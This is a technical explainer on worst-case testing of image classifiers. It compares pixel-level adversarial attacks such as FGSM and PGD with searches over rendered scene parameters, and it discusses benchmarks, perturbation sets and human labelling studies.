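# Worst-case testing of image classifiers: changing the pixels versus changing the scene

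## What does an adversarial attack on an image classifier do?

An image classifier is a program, today usually a neural network, that assigns an image a label from a fixed list. An adversarial attack searches for a small change to the image that makes the classifier return a wrong label. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025), a survey of such attacks, gives a typical case. VGG-19, an older network, labelled a photograph of a robin correctly with 98.23% confidence. It gave a wrong label after an attack shifted each colour value by at most 4 parts in 255, although the two pictures look the same to a person.

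Researchers can run the same kind of search over changes to the scene. They rotate the object, move the camera or change the lighting, and render each candidate with graphics software. Whether they change the pixels or the scene, they are looking for the classifier's worst case within a set of allowed changes. Most of the terminology comes from the work on pixels.

### The classifier, its loss and the gradient

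A classifier receives an image as an array of numbers. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 of them, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. Each value usually lies between 0 and 1 in steps of 1/255, because ordinary image files store 8 bits per value. The network computes one score per class from these numbers, and the softmax formula then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. ImageNet, the standard large collection of labelled photographs, has 1,000 classes.

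The loss measures how badly the classifier did on one image. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the classifier gave to the right label. A probability of 0.98 gives a loss of 0.02, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6.

Training means computing how the loss changes with each weight (the adjustable numbers inside the network) and shifting the weights to lower the loss. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes these derivatives, can also compute the derivative of the loss with respect to each of the 150,528 inputs. The list of these input derivatives is the gradient with respect to the pixels. A positive entry means that slightly raising that colour value raises the loss. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the pixels to increase the loss.

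### The pixel norm ball

With no limit the task is trivial: as Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, remark, replacing a cat by a dog is not an interesting attack. A test therefore needs a perturbation set, the changes that it allows. For pixels the standard set is a pixel norm ball, which contains every image x′ whose difference from the original x has size at most ε (epsilon):

‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

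The "size" of a change depends on the norm. Under the ℓ∞ norm, it is the largest change to any single value. With ε = 8/255, a value stored as 100 can become anything from 92 to 108, and every other value can change by just as much at the same time. Under the ℓ2 norm, size is the Euclidean length of the whole difference, so a big change in one corner leaves less room for changes elsewhere.

Using the ball assumes that small changes under the chosen measure do not alter the true class, as Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) state in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. This assumption can only hold for small ε. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that an attacker who can change every pixel value by more than 0.5 can turn any picture uniformly grey.

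Given the correct label y and the loss L, the attacker searches the ball for the x′ that maximizes L(x′, y). This is a worst-case search, and a search over scenes has the same form with different candidates. Finding the exact maximum is usually infeasible for a deep network, so practical attacks approximate it.

### One step: the fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed a very cheap approximation. Suppose that near x the loss behaves like a straight-line function of the pixels. Then the best move inside an ℓ∞ ball is to push every value by the full ε, in whichever direction raises the loss:

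x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

In practice:

1. Run the image through the network and compute the loss for the right label.
2. Backpropagate to get the gradient with respect to the pixels.
3. Keep only the sign of each entry.
4. Add ε times these signs to the image, and clip any value that leaves the range from 0 to 1.

This takes one forward and one backward pass through the network. On MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues used ε = 0.25 and raised the error rate of a simple softmax classifier to 99.9%. A maxout network, a deeper model of the time, misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits. People can still read the digits at that ε because the originals are almost pure black and white.

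Why should so slight a change do so much? Their explanation starts from a linear score, a weighted sum of the inputs. Take a 224 by 224 colour image, let every weight be either +0.001 or −0.001, and set ε = 8/255, or about 0.0314. If the perturbation matches the sign of every weight, all 150,528 small contributions push the same way. With m for the size of a weight and n for the number of inputs, the score moves by

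ε · m · n = 0.0314 × 0.001 × 150,528 ≈ 4.7

Now toss a coin for each sign instead. Most of the contributions cancel, and the sum of n random signs is typically about √n in size:

ε · m · √n = 0.0314 × 0.001 × 388 ≈ 0.012

Both perturbations change every colour value by the same amount, but the one with aligned signs has 388 times the effect of the other. If the score is the log-odds of the right label in a two-class problem, a shift of 4.7 lowers a classifier's confidence in the right answer from 95% to below 15%, while a shift of 0.012 leaves it at 95%. The advantage of aligned signs grows with the number of inputs, so large images are more vulnerable than small ones.

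Deep networks are not linear, though, and the linear explanation has not fully held up. Many are piecewise linear, meaning that they divide the space of images into regions and behave linearly within each. If the linear explanation were right, an image and its fast-gradient version should fall in the same region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports measurements in which they did not, and in which the network was more non-linear along the gradient-sign direction than along a random one. The arithmetic still shows how many tiny changes can add up. But a single step relies on a linear approximation that is only rough, which is a reason to take several steps.

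### Many steps: projected gradient descent

Mądry and colleagues made the multi-step version the standard attack. Despite its name, projected gradient descent climbs the loss here (it descends on the loss's negative). It begins at a random point in the ball and repeats

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xᵗ, y)) )

where α is a step size smaller than ε and Π, the projection, moves any point that has left the ball back to the nearest point inside. For an ℓ∞ ball the projection just clips each value separately. Suppose one colour value was 100 in the original, ε is 8 and α is 2 on the 0 to 255 scale, and the random start puts the value at 105. Two upward steps take it to 107 and then 109, and the projection returns it to 108. The network supplies a fresh gradient at each step, so the sign can flip and the value can come back down. The attacker may also restart from several random points and keep the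 result with the highest loss.

A hill-climbing attack can get stuck at a peak in the loss that is lower than the highest one. To test how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues ran the attack from 100,000 random starts on each of five example images. The peaks it reached were far apart but had nearly the same loss, with no extreme outliers. The researchers conjectured that no other first-order search, meaning one that follows the gradient of the loss, would find much higher peaks. Isolated higher peaks could still exist that such searches would not reach.

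Taking more steps makes the attack more effective. One network was tested on CIFAR-10, a set of 32 by 32 pixel photographs in ten classes, with attacks limited to ε = 8/255. It had gone through adversarial training, the standard defence, which trains a network on images produced by an attack. It correctly classified 87.3% of unaltered test images, 56.1% of those altered by the fast gradient sign method, 50.0% after seven steps of projected gradient descent, and 45.8% after twenty.

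Robust accuracy is the share of test cases that the classifier still gets right after the search. The attack success rate is the share for which the search finds a misclassified candidate. The two add up to 100% only if they cover the same cases, and papers differ on whether an image that the classifier got wrong before the attack counts as a success.

### Average case, random noise and worst case

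Ordinary test accuracy measures a classifier's average-case performance on images drawn from the usual source. Adding random noise to each image widens the sample but still measures an average. A worst-case search instead looks for the perturbation of each image that causes the largest error.

Random noise is a poor substitute for that maximum, as the coin-toss calculation suggests and as Goodfellow and colleagues found in training. A maxout network trained on digits with random ±ε noise misclassified 86.2% of fast-gradient examples, barely below the 89.4% without noise. Training on fast-gradient examples reduced the error to 17.9%.

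Security is the obvious reason to test the worst case, but Carlini and colleagues give two others that don't require an attacker. One is the gap between people and machines, since a classifier that beats humans on clean images may do no better than random guessing after changes that people barely notice. The other is rare failures, which random testing can miss. If a system fails once in a billion random situations, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of catching the failure, so the tester can't distinguish the system from one that never fails. A directed search might find the failure. If a strong search finds none, random disturbances of the same kind are very unlikely to cause one. A successful search proves that a failure exists but doesn't show how often it would occur by chance.

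Robust accuracy is still an average over images, though it uses the worst perturbation for each one. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) points out that a score of 90% does not show which images are easiest to attack or how small a perturbation would be enough.

### Access to gradients, or only to outputs

Both algorithms above need the gradient, so the attacker must have the network's weights. This is called the white-box setting. In the black-box setting, the attacker can submit images and see only the outputs, which may be all the probabilities or just the top label. A gradient-free search uses only those outputs. In intermediate cases, the attacker may know, for example, the network's design but not its weights.

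Carlini and colleagues recommend testing in the white-box setting, since a classifier that withstands an attacker with full knowledge also withstands one with less. However, some defences distort the gradients, a problem called gradient masking, so a gradient-based search misses damaging images that still exist. This is one reason AutoAttack, the usual test today, combines four methods. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists them: two variants of projected gradient descent with automatic step sizes, a third gradient-based attack called FAB, and Square Attack, which uses only the classifier's outputs.

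A weak attack makes a classifier look more robust than it is. *RobustBench*, the main public ranking of robust classifiers, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, includes a small demonstration on 50 CIFAR-10 images. One network has 58% robust accuracy under plain projected gradient descent, but only 52% under two of the AutoAttack methods. Robust accuracy measured with any particular attack is therefore an upper limit on the true value. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) treats every fixed attack as a stand-in for the true worst case, useful only to the extent that it can be expected to find images that fool the classifier if they exist.

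### Where pixel robustness stands in 2026

The best entries in the RobustBench tables, all for ℓ∞ balls and AutoAttack, are these:

| Test | Best robust accuracy | Same network, clean images | Ordinary network, clean / robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | 73.71% | 93.68% | 94.78% / 0.00% |
| CIFAR-100, ε = 8/255 | 42.66% | 75.22% | not listed |
| ImageNet, ε = 4/255 | 59.68% | 78.62% | 76.52% / 0.00% |

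Networks without a defence have zero accuracy under attack. On CIFAR-10, the best defended network scores far higher than the 45.8% reached in 2017, and on a harder test. But the newest entries in these tables date from 2024, and the ImageNet leader still fails on four images in ten, even though the attack is allowed only half as large a change as on CIFAR-10. Rando and colleagues call robustness within norm balls a "toy" problem that remains "largely unsolved".

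Small differences between these figures mean little. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, report 62.3% for a Swin-L network on 1,000 ImageNet images, while the RobustBench tables list two Swin-L networks at just under 60%. The ranking also changes with ε. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, found that varying ε moved all ten ImageNet defences they compared under the ℓ∞ norm by at least two places.

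Robustness also costs ordinary accuracy, which the table hides, because the robust ImageNet leader is a much larger network than the ordinary one beside it. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 186 robust networks with undefended ones of the same or a similar design. The average loss on clean images was 8.5 percentage points on ImageNet and 17.5 on CIFAR-100. (Bunzel's robust accuracies do not always match the RobustBench tables: one CIFAR-10 network has 75.28% in the first and 73.10% in the second.)

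Robust classifiers also don't classify images the way people do. Reznik and colleagues made 1,008 images on which two robust classifiers confidently disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Seventeen robust classifiers that weren't used to make the images matched individual participants 67.3% of the time, while participants matched one another 81.3% of the time. This is a fairer test than using the four classifiers that were used to make the images. Those four matched people about half the time on their own disagreements, but the design nearly guarantees that, because a participant's choice could match only one classifier in each pair.

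### Renderers and scene parameters

Reznik and colleagues made those images by searching over the values of 130 numbers that they fed into BigGAN, a neural network that turns such numbers into pictures, rather than by editing pixels. A renderer, the kind of program used to make video games and animated films, also computes an image from numbers, but its numbers have a plain meaning because they describe a scene. That description is the underlying form: the object's shape and surface, its pose, the position of the camera and the lights. The numbers that specify it are the scene parameters z, and the renderer acts as an image-making map g, so the image is x = g(z). A simple set-up might have six parameters, with three angles for the object's pose, one distance for the camera and two angles for the direction of the light. Turning a chair by ten degrees changes one of the six, yet it can change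 thousands of pixel values, many of them by far more than 8/255.

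## How is a search over scenes related to an attack on pixels?

Both kinds of search solve one optimisation problem. Take a classifier f with loss L, a right label y, an image-making map g and a perturbation set S. The search looks for the z in S that reaches

max L(f(g(z)), y)  over all z in S

If g is the identity map, which returns its input unchanged, then z is the image itself, S is usually a pixel norm ball, and the formula describes a pixel attack. This attack changes the surface form, the array of pixel values that reaches the classifier. If g is a renderer, z holds scene parameters and the search changes the underlying form.

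The loss is a stand-in for misclassification, but a correctly classified candidate can have a higher loss than a misclassified one. For example, if one candidate gives the right label a probability of 0.30 and no other label more than 0.10, while a second gives the right label 0.40 and a wrong one 0.60, the first has the higher loss (1.20 against 0.92), but only the second is misclassified. *Affine-Invariant Robust Training* (2020), which searches over geometric transformations of an image, therefore ranks misclassified candidates above correctly classified ones and uses the loss to break ties. This ranking works for searches over both pixels and scenes.

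Because the two searches have the same form, a pixel attack can be converted into a scene attack fairly mechanically. In *Analyzing and Improving Neural Networks by Generating Semantic Counterexamples through Differentiable Rendering*, Jain, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) replace the perturbation δ added to the image x with a perturbation π added to the scene parameters, and use the chain rule to carry gradients through the renderer. They converted three standard attacks this way, including a variant of projected gradient descent. The weak point, which they note in a footnote, is measuring the size of π. Pixel values all share one unit, but scene parameters mix angles, distances and lamp power, so no single norm is the obvious choice. For a parameter such as the weather, addition itself must also be defined.

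### Where the two terms come from

Shu, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Identifying Model Weakness with Adversarial Examiner*, draw the distinction between surface form and underlying form, but they use the second term more narrowly. They write the image as x = g(z, s). Here z is the 3D object, which settles the right label, and s is whatever else the renderer needs, such as the camera and the lighting. (They apply the same split to language, where z is the meaning a speaker wants to convey and s might settle the choice between two synonyms.) Their test finds the worst s for each object and then averages over objects:

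average over z of [ max over s of L(f(g(z, s)), y(z)) ]

In this notation, the object's underlying form stays fixed during the search and only the viewing conditions vary. We can describe the same test by putting the object, the camera and the lights into one list z and letting the search change only some entries. This second notation also covers searches that bend the object itself.

Shu and colleagues list two differences between their method and an adversarial attack. First, their method varies the scene instead of the pixels directly, so pixel values change by much more than a norm ball would allow. The second difference, which they consider more important, is the starting point. A pixel attack has a natural starting point, the unaltered image, and stays close to it. A scene has no "canonical" camera position or lamp setting, so their search begins with the whole range of scene parameters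 s and moves around widely.

The second difference is less firm than the first. Jain and colleagues start from a given scene and look for a small change to it, as a pixel attacker would, and the formula also allows a search over a huge set of images with no original at the centre. Shu and colleagues describe a choice of S. It is a natural choice for scenes because a chair seen from behind is still a chair, whereas pixel changes of comparable size could turn the picture into anything.

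### Cases between pixels and scenes

Several well-known attacks fall between the two, and they help to show what the choice of g does.

Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, transform an ordinary photograph by searching over three numbers: a rotation angle, a horizontal shift and a vertical shift. Here g is a short formula that moves each pixel to its new position and interpolates between neighbours, without a 3D model. They allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to about 10% of the image size, and tried every combination on a grid of 31 angles and 5 by 5 shifts. Searching these 775 candidates per image lowered an ordinary ImageNet network's accuracy from 76% to 31%. Rotating a photograph in its own plane gives nearly the picture that a camera would take if someone rolled it by the same angle, so this is already close to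 a change of scene. The main visible difference is in the corners, which the formula fills with black where a camera would have recorded more of the surroundings. *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation* (2026) still uses this kind of small search. It varies camera roll by up to 30 degrees either way, to imitate an aircraft in turbulence or evasive manoeuvres, and then adds contrast as a second parameter.

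A smooth warp gives the search much more freedom. *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) gives every pixel its own small horizontal and vertical displacement. Each new pixel is a weighted average of the four original pixels around the point its displacement leads to, so the warp can move colours but can't create one outside the range of the pixels it averages. Instead of setting a hard limit, the attack adds a penalty to its objective for each difference between the displacements of neighbouring pixels. With that penalty, 99.56% of the attacks on one CIFAR-10 network succeeded. *Joint Adversarial Training* (2019) does set a hard limit, and writes the warp attack as a maximum of the loss over a set of allowed displacement fields. This is the common formula with the displacement field as z.

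Texture attacks are harder to classify as changes to the pixels or to the scene. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) keeps a 3D object's shape and searches for colours to paint on it so that renderings fool the classifier from any viewpoint. At each step, the search computes the mean loss over a batch of 40 poses, so a single test optimizes over textures and averages over poses. *Crafting Physical Adversarial Examples by Combining Differentiable and Physically Based Renders* (2025) later applied the approach to a physical object, attaching computed textures to a model car, which an object detector then missed.

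*Beyond Pixel Norm-Balls* (Liu, Tao and colleagues, 2018) says that changing an object's texture is hardly a change of scene. It counts texture attacks as variants of the pixel norm ball because they treat each coloured dot as independent of its neighbours. This seems right for a single view. Each dot on the visible surface lands on a few pixels, so choosing the dots is almost the same as choosing the pixels, apart from the shading and the background. The argument is weaker for many views, because one texture has to work in all of them, while a pixel attacker can choose a new perturbation for each image.

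A search can vary the object's shape too. *MeshAdv* (2018) uses one pipeline to alter either the texture or the mesh, the net of triangles that makes up the surface, and fools classifiers with slight changes to either. A shape search can involve thousands of variables. For *Strike (with) a Pose* (2018), Alcorn, Li and colleagues bought 30 objects with an average of 9,908 triangles each. A closed mesh of that size has about 5,000 corners, each with three coordinates, or about 15,000 numbers to vary.

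| Search | What z holds | Numbers in z, for a 224 by 224 colour image |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel attack | every colour value | 150,528 |
| Smooth warp | two displacements per pixel | 100,352 |
| Painted texture | three colour values per dot | depends on the texture; 49,152 at 128 by 128 |
| Object shape | three coordinates per corner | about 15,000 for a mesh like those above |
| Object pose | three angles and three distances | 6 |
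| Image rotation and shift | one angle and two distances | 3 |

The table's order does not follow the distinction between surface and underlying form. Rotating a photograph, which changes the surface form, has the fewest parameters, while reshaping an object, which changes the underlying form, has thousands.

### Does scene search generalise pixel attacks?

Hamdi, Müller and Ghanem (2018), in *SADA*, present their method for attacking simulated environments as a general framework that has pixel attacks as a special case. In their table of cases, the parameters of a pixel attack are the noise values added to an image, and the parameters of an attack on an object detector are the camera pose, the object and the light. For a self-driving program they are things like the road's shape and the weather, and a score for the whole drive replaces the loss on one image. Spelled out for classifiers,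 the argument runs like this:

1. A pixel attack maximises the loss over the images in some set, usually a norm ball.
2. Any image can serve as its own description, with the identity map as g.
3. So every pixel attack is an instance of the common formula.
4. A renderer is another possible g, so every scene search is an instance as well.

All four steps hold, so the formula is more general than either search. Concluding that a scene search can find whatever a pixel attack can find would require a fifth premise, that the renderer, with the parameters it is given, can produce every image in the norm ball. This premise is almost never true in practice.

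Alcorn and colleagues' search varies only an object's position and orientation, keeping its shape and texture, the background, the camera and the lights fixed. Six numbers determine each image, so the images form a surface of at most six dimensions inside a space of 150,528 dimensions. The surface can have fewer than six dimensions because some parameters may have no effect. *A Theory for Optical flow-based Transport on Image Manifolds* (2011) gives the example of a uniformly coloured sphere, which looks the same however it turns, so all its rotations yield a single image. By a rough count, the surface also contains far fewer images than a pixel attack can choose from. With 100 settings for each of the six parameters, the renderer can make 10¹² images. An ℓ∞ ball with ε = 8/255 allows 17 values for each colour value that isn't near black or white, so it holds up to 17^150,528 images, a number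 with about 185,000 digits.

### Which pixel changes can a small scene change produce?

The Jacobian of g answers this for small changes. It is a table J of derivatives, with one row for each colour value and one column for each scene parameter, and each entry is the rate at which that colour value changes as that parameter changes. For six pose parameters J has 150,528 rows and 6 columns. A small change Δz to the scene gives

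g(z + Δz) ≈ g(z) + J Δz

Each column of J has as many entries as the image, so it can be viewed as a picture. The product J Δz is a weighted sum of these six pictures, and to this approximation a small change of pose can change the pixels only by such a sum.

The appearance of each column depends on the parameter. For geometric transformations of an image, *A Study of Image Analysis with Tangent Distance* (2014) derives that the columns are proportional to the image's spatial derivatives, the rates at which brightness changes from one point to the next. The column for a sideways shift is thus close to zero across a clear sky and large along the outline of a roof. The column for rotation about the centre is similar, but edges further from the centre are weighted more heavily, since a turn moves them further. A turn of one degree moves a point 100 pixels from the centre by 1.7 pixels. For the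 brightness of a lamp, the column is the image of the scene lit by that lamp alone, at least before the camera's processing changes the values. None of these columns has speckles in the sky, so combining them cannot produce noise that speckles the sky.

The Jacobian also connects the gradients of the two searches. By the chain rule,

∇_z L = Jᵀ ∇ₓL

so the derivative of the loss with respect to, say, the yaw angle comes from multiplying the pixel gradient by the yaw column entry by entry and adding up the products. A pixel attack can exploit every entry of ∇ₓL. A pose search gets only the part that lies along its six columns. If the pixel gradient bore no relation to those columns, that part would typically be √(6/150,528) of the gradient's length, or about 0.6%. The true share is probably larger, since classifiers respond to edges and the columns consist largely of edges, but some loss of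 this kind is unavoidable.

Scene changes partly make up for this by being larger. In the linear example of the first section, an aligned perturbation of 8/255 moved the score by 4.7, and a random one of the same size moved it by 0.012. A random perturbation that changed every value by 1, the full range, would move it by about 0.39.

When the image has sharp edges, the linear approximation holds only for small changes to the scene. In *The multiscale structure of non-differentiable image manifolds*, Wakin, Donoho and colleagues studied families of images made by moving or turning simple objects. They found that sharp edges make these families nowhere differentiable in the idealised case of unlimited resolution, because a point switches from black to white at once when an edge passes over it. Real pixels average the light over a small area, which restores a usable derivative for most scene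 settings, but that derivative describes the change only until the edge has crossed about one pixel. *A Theory for Optical flow-based Transport on Image Manifolds* describes smoothing the images first to make their derivatives well defined.

### An example in which neither set contains the other

If a wall has vertical black and white stripes, each exactly one pixel wide in the image, the columns of pixels alternate between 0 and 1. Shifting the view sideways by one pixel turns every black column white and every white column black. All 150,528 values change by 1, which is the largest change possible and about 32 times the usual limit of 8/255, yet a person would see the same striped wall.

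Shifts by a fraction of a pixel allow an exact comparison. If each pixel records the average brightness over its width, a shift by a fraction t of a pixel changes the black columns from 0 to t and the white ones from 1 to 1 − t. At t = 0.5 the image is uniformly grey. The largest change to any pixel value is t, so the norm ball contains only shifts of up to 8/255 of a pixel. If S contains all shifts from 0 to 1 pixel, the ball covers about 3% of S.

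Most of the ball is also missing from S. A shift gives every black column the same new value, so no shift can produce random noise of ±8/255 or change a single pixel by 1/255. The two sets overlap only from t = 0 to t = 0.031.

The stripes also show how sharp edges can prevent the Jacobian from existing. A small shift to the left produces the same picture as an equal shift to the right, so near the starting point the black columns have the value |t|. This function has a corner at t = 0, so it has no derivative there.

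One-pixel stripes are an extreme case, but *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) notes that for most images a one-pixel shift is large in any of the usual norms, even though it is subtle to people. By contrast, the measure that Xiao and colleagues use for warps counts only differences between neighbouring displacements, so it is zero when the entire image moves by one pixel. Pixel norms also don't reliably reflect how far an object has moved. If a black disk slides across a white background, the ℓ2 distance from the original image grows only until the disk no longer overlaps its starting position, then stays the same however far the disk goes. Liu and colleagues compared scene changes with a pixel attack at the same ℓ∞ difference, about 0.82. The changes of lighting and shape still gave realistic pictures, but the pixel attack did not.

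*Adversarial Attacks Beyond the Image Space* (2017) uses surface directions, lighting and material as its parameters. It reports that most pixel attacks fail after one finds approximate values of these parameters for the attacked image and renders a new image from them. We would expect this if the renderer cannot produce the harmful part of the perturbation.

Someone could save the stronger claim by adding a poster that fills the camera's view and making the colour of every dot on it a scene parameter. The renderer could then produce any image, including every image in the norm ball. This would make the fifth premise true, but only because changing the poster's dots amounts to changing the pixels. Whether a scene search covers a pixel attack therefore depends on which parameters the tester lets vary, and tests that vary only pose, camera and lighting leave out the necessary ones.

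### More parameters, or better ones?

If one perturbation set contains another, the larger set's worst case is at least as bad, so robust accuracy on it can't exceed robust accuracy on the smaller set, provided that both searches find the true worst case. If neither set contains the other, the score on one doesn't limit the score on the other.

The number of parameters an attacker can vary only partly determines how strong the attack can be. *Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (Joshi, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2019) describes the dimension of the set of perturbed inputs as the attacker's "capacity". The paper tests this idea on synthetic images of 100 pixels, restricting the perturbation to sums of k fixed patterns, much as the columns of a Jacobian would. The classifier's accuracy fell as k rose. For a simple linear classifier, the paper also proves an upper limit on the error, in which k takes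 the place of the number of pixels in the corresponding result for pixel attacks. This limit also depends on how well the patterns line up with the classifier's weights.

Their experiments on faces support this. The target was a network that labelled the gender of people in photographs with 99.7% accuracy, and the attacks used generative networks to alter chosen features of a face. Changing only the shape of the nose reduced accuracy to 14%, and changing eyeglasses, chubbiness and paleness together reduced it to 3%. But an attack that varied five features through a different generative network left accuracy at 70.4%. The choice of features and generative network evidently mattered more than the number of features.

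An attack can be strong even when it searches only a low-dimensional set of images. Alcorn and colleagues sampled random poses for 30 objects, varying six parameters and keeping everything else in the scene fixed. Across all 30 objects, the classifier gave the renderings 990 of the 1,000 ImageNet labels.

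## Which changes may a test allow, and do they leave the right answer unchanged?

An answer that differs from the original label counts as a failure only if that label still holds for the changed image. If a search turns an image of a cat into an image of a dog and the classifier answers "dog", the classifier is right, even though the loss for "cat" is high and the attack seems to have worked.

People usually judge whether a change leaves the right answer the same. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) represents their judgement as a function called the labelling oracle, which gives each image its true class or a special value if it has none. A changed image can keep its class, move to another one or become unrecognisable. People can't check every image that a search tries, so testers choose a perturbation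 set, a set of allowed changes that they expect to leave the label the same.

### A small epsilon

Tests that change pixels limit the change to a small ε so that the right answer should stay the same, and the value of ε is largely a matter of convention. *SORA* (2026), a paper on adversarial training, uses 8/255 for most of its datasets because earlier work did. It lowers ε to 3/255 for the greyscale images of TissueMNIST, to avoid changing the true label by accident. Much larger changes are common for the handwritten digits of MNIST, where researchers often use an ε of 0.3, almost ten times 8/255.

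Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, found that a ball of this size around one digit can contain other digits. They looked for invariance-based adversarial examples, the reverse of ordinary ones: images whose right label has changed while the classifier's answer has not. Their first attack used the ℓ0 norm, which counts how many pixels change and ignores by how much:

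1. Take a test digit, say an 8.
2. Rotate, shift, shear and resize the training digits that have other labels, and pick the result closest to the 8. Say it is a 3.
3. Mark the pixels where the two differ by more than half the full range, and group them into clusters.
4. Copy various combinations of clusters onto the 8, and let a generative network choose the result that looks most like a real digit.

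The first attack typically changed 25 of the 784 pixels. The second, a simpler attack for the ℓ∞ norm, moved every pixel towards the target digit by at most 0.3. Neither attack used the classifiers that the researchers later tested.

Forty people then labelled the results. The researchers had made one ℓ0 and one ℓ∞ version of each of 100 random test digits, and half of what each person saw was unaltered. All the participants labelled 98 of the 100 unaltered digits correctly, so careless answers can't explain much. The ℓ0 attack changed the label people gave in 55% of cases and the ℓ∞ attack in 21%. Under a stricter count, which requires at least 70% of viewers to agree on the same new label, the numbers fall to 48 and 14 out of 100. The higher figures probably include every image whose most common answer was new. (Tramèr and colleagues give 55 for the stricter count, but they also list 34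 digits that kept their label and 18 without a consensus, which would make 107.)

With changes limited to ε = 0.4, Tramèr and colleagues' automatic method changed the label people gave in 37% of cases. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor, and 88% of these edits changed people's label. They tested both sets on a classifier proven to be at least 87% accurate under any change of up to 0.4. On the automatic set, it gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the handmade set, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but it assumes that no change of up to 0.4 alters the right label.

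A toy classifier from Jacobsen and colleagues' paper shows how this can happen. It first rounds every pixel to 0 or 1. A change of 0.4 can raise a black pixel to 0.4 or lower a white one to 0.6, and rounding undoes both. No change of that size to a black and white digit can therefore alter the classifier's answer, even though people can see a new grey stroke or notice that an old one has faded. The usual robustness test would give this classifier a perfect score for ignoring these changes.

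Choosing a better ε only partly solves the problem, because the smallest change that alters the correct label differs from image to image. For example, a small change can turn a 1 into a 7. If ε is below the smallest such change for a given image, the test leaves out many larger, harmless changes, and if ε is above it, the test penalises some right answers.

Tramèr and colleagues conclude that finding an ideal measure of distance between images is as hard as solving the classification task itself. Under such a measure, for example, any two images of cats would be closer to each other than either is to an image of something else. Anyone who had this measure could correctly label any new image by finding the nearest of a few labelled examples, one per class.

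Ordinary norms are far from this ideal on photographs. In one of their examples, replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple is an ℓ2 change of 19, and random noise of the same length is imperceptible. Large changes can differ just as much in their effects. Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, made drastic changes to CIFAR-10 images under which a network kept its correct answer. A second network, standing in for human viewers, still recognised 48.5% of them, but only about 15% when random noise of the same ℓ2 length replaced the designed change. (Borji also ran a pilot with people, but there were only five.)

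The problem also affects the standard tests. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) presents the network that leads the CIFAR-10 table in the first section, with 73.71% robust accuracy. The paper reports that people also misclassified many of the attacked images that the network got wrong. Some of the missing 26 percentage points therefore don't reflect real errors by the network, and a score of 100% would be a bad sign because it would require giving images labels that people disagree with.

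### A known object, seen from somewhere

A rendered test gets its label from the 3D model, so the right answer for a chair is still "chair" however many pixels change. This is an advantage over a norm ball, but the picture may no longer show what the object is. Testers therefore also limit distance, light and angle.

The effect of distance is the easiest to calculate. If a camera has a vertical field of view of 50 degrees and takes images 224 pixels high, a chair one metre tall is 48 pixels high in the image at 5 metres and 2.4 pixels high at 100 metres, too small for anyone to identify. With the lamps off, every object gives the same black image. A search without limits on distance and light would soon find such scenes and count them as classifier failures.

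Angles are harder to limit, because the bad ones depend on the object. A painting seen exactly from the side looks like a thin line. Vision researchers call a view like this, which hides the object's 3D structure, accidental. In *Not all Views are Created Equal*, Michalkiewicz, Bai and colleagues (2024) separated accidental views from those that are merely rare in training photographs. They rendered 8,200 household objects from 72 directions each and measured how quickly a network's internal description of the object changed from one view to the next. They then clustered the most unstable views into two groups, accidental and rare. CLIP, a network that matches images with text, ranked the right category first for 40.23% of stable views, 22.47% of rare ones and 0.84% of accidental ones.

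Accidental views should not be counted as the same kind of mistake as rare ones. Across nine networks, the sets of accidental views overlapped moderately (0.52 on average, where 1 is complete overlap), while the sets of rare views hardly overlapped (0.12). This fits the idea that accidental views come from the object's geometry and rare ones from each network's training. The sorting is rough, though, since CLIP's accidental group matched a human annotator's judgement in only 69% of cases.

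Rotation can also change an object's class. A 6 turned upside down is a 9, and an N turned by 90 degrees is a Z. In *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (2026), nine people judged whether one written character was a rotated copy of another, at angles of up to 90 degrees, and made no mistakes. Ambiguity therefore doesn't explain why models fail the same task. But the result doesn't show that rotation leaves the right answer unchanged, because a person can recognize a Z as a rotated N and still read it as a Z.

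### Can people recognise objects in unusual poses?

In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) tested how well people and image classifiers recognize rotated objects. They rendered 3D models from 51 ImageNet categories without a background, first upright and then in 180 random rotations each. For every object they kept one rotation that EfficientNet, a strong image classifier, labelled correctly and, where there was one, a rotation that it got wrong, which gave 147 images. Twenty-four people and a dozen other models chose between the right label and a wrong one, usually taken from EfficientNet's top predictions, so random guessing would score 50%.

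| Who answered | Upright | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, image shown for 150 milliseconds | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, image shown for 40 milliseconds | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Five image classifiers, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |
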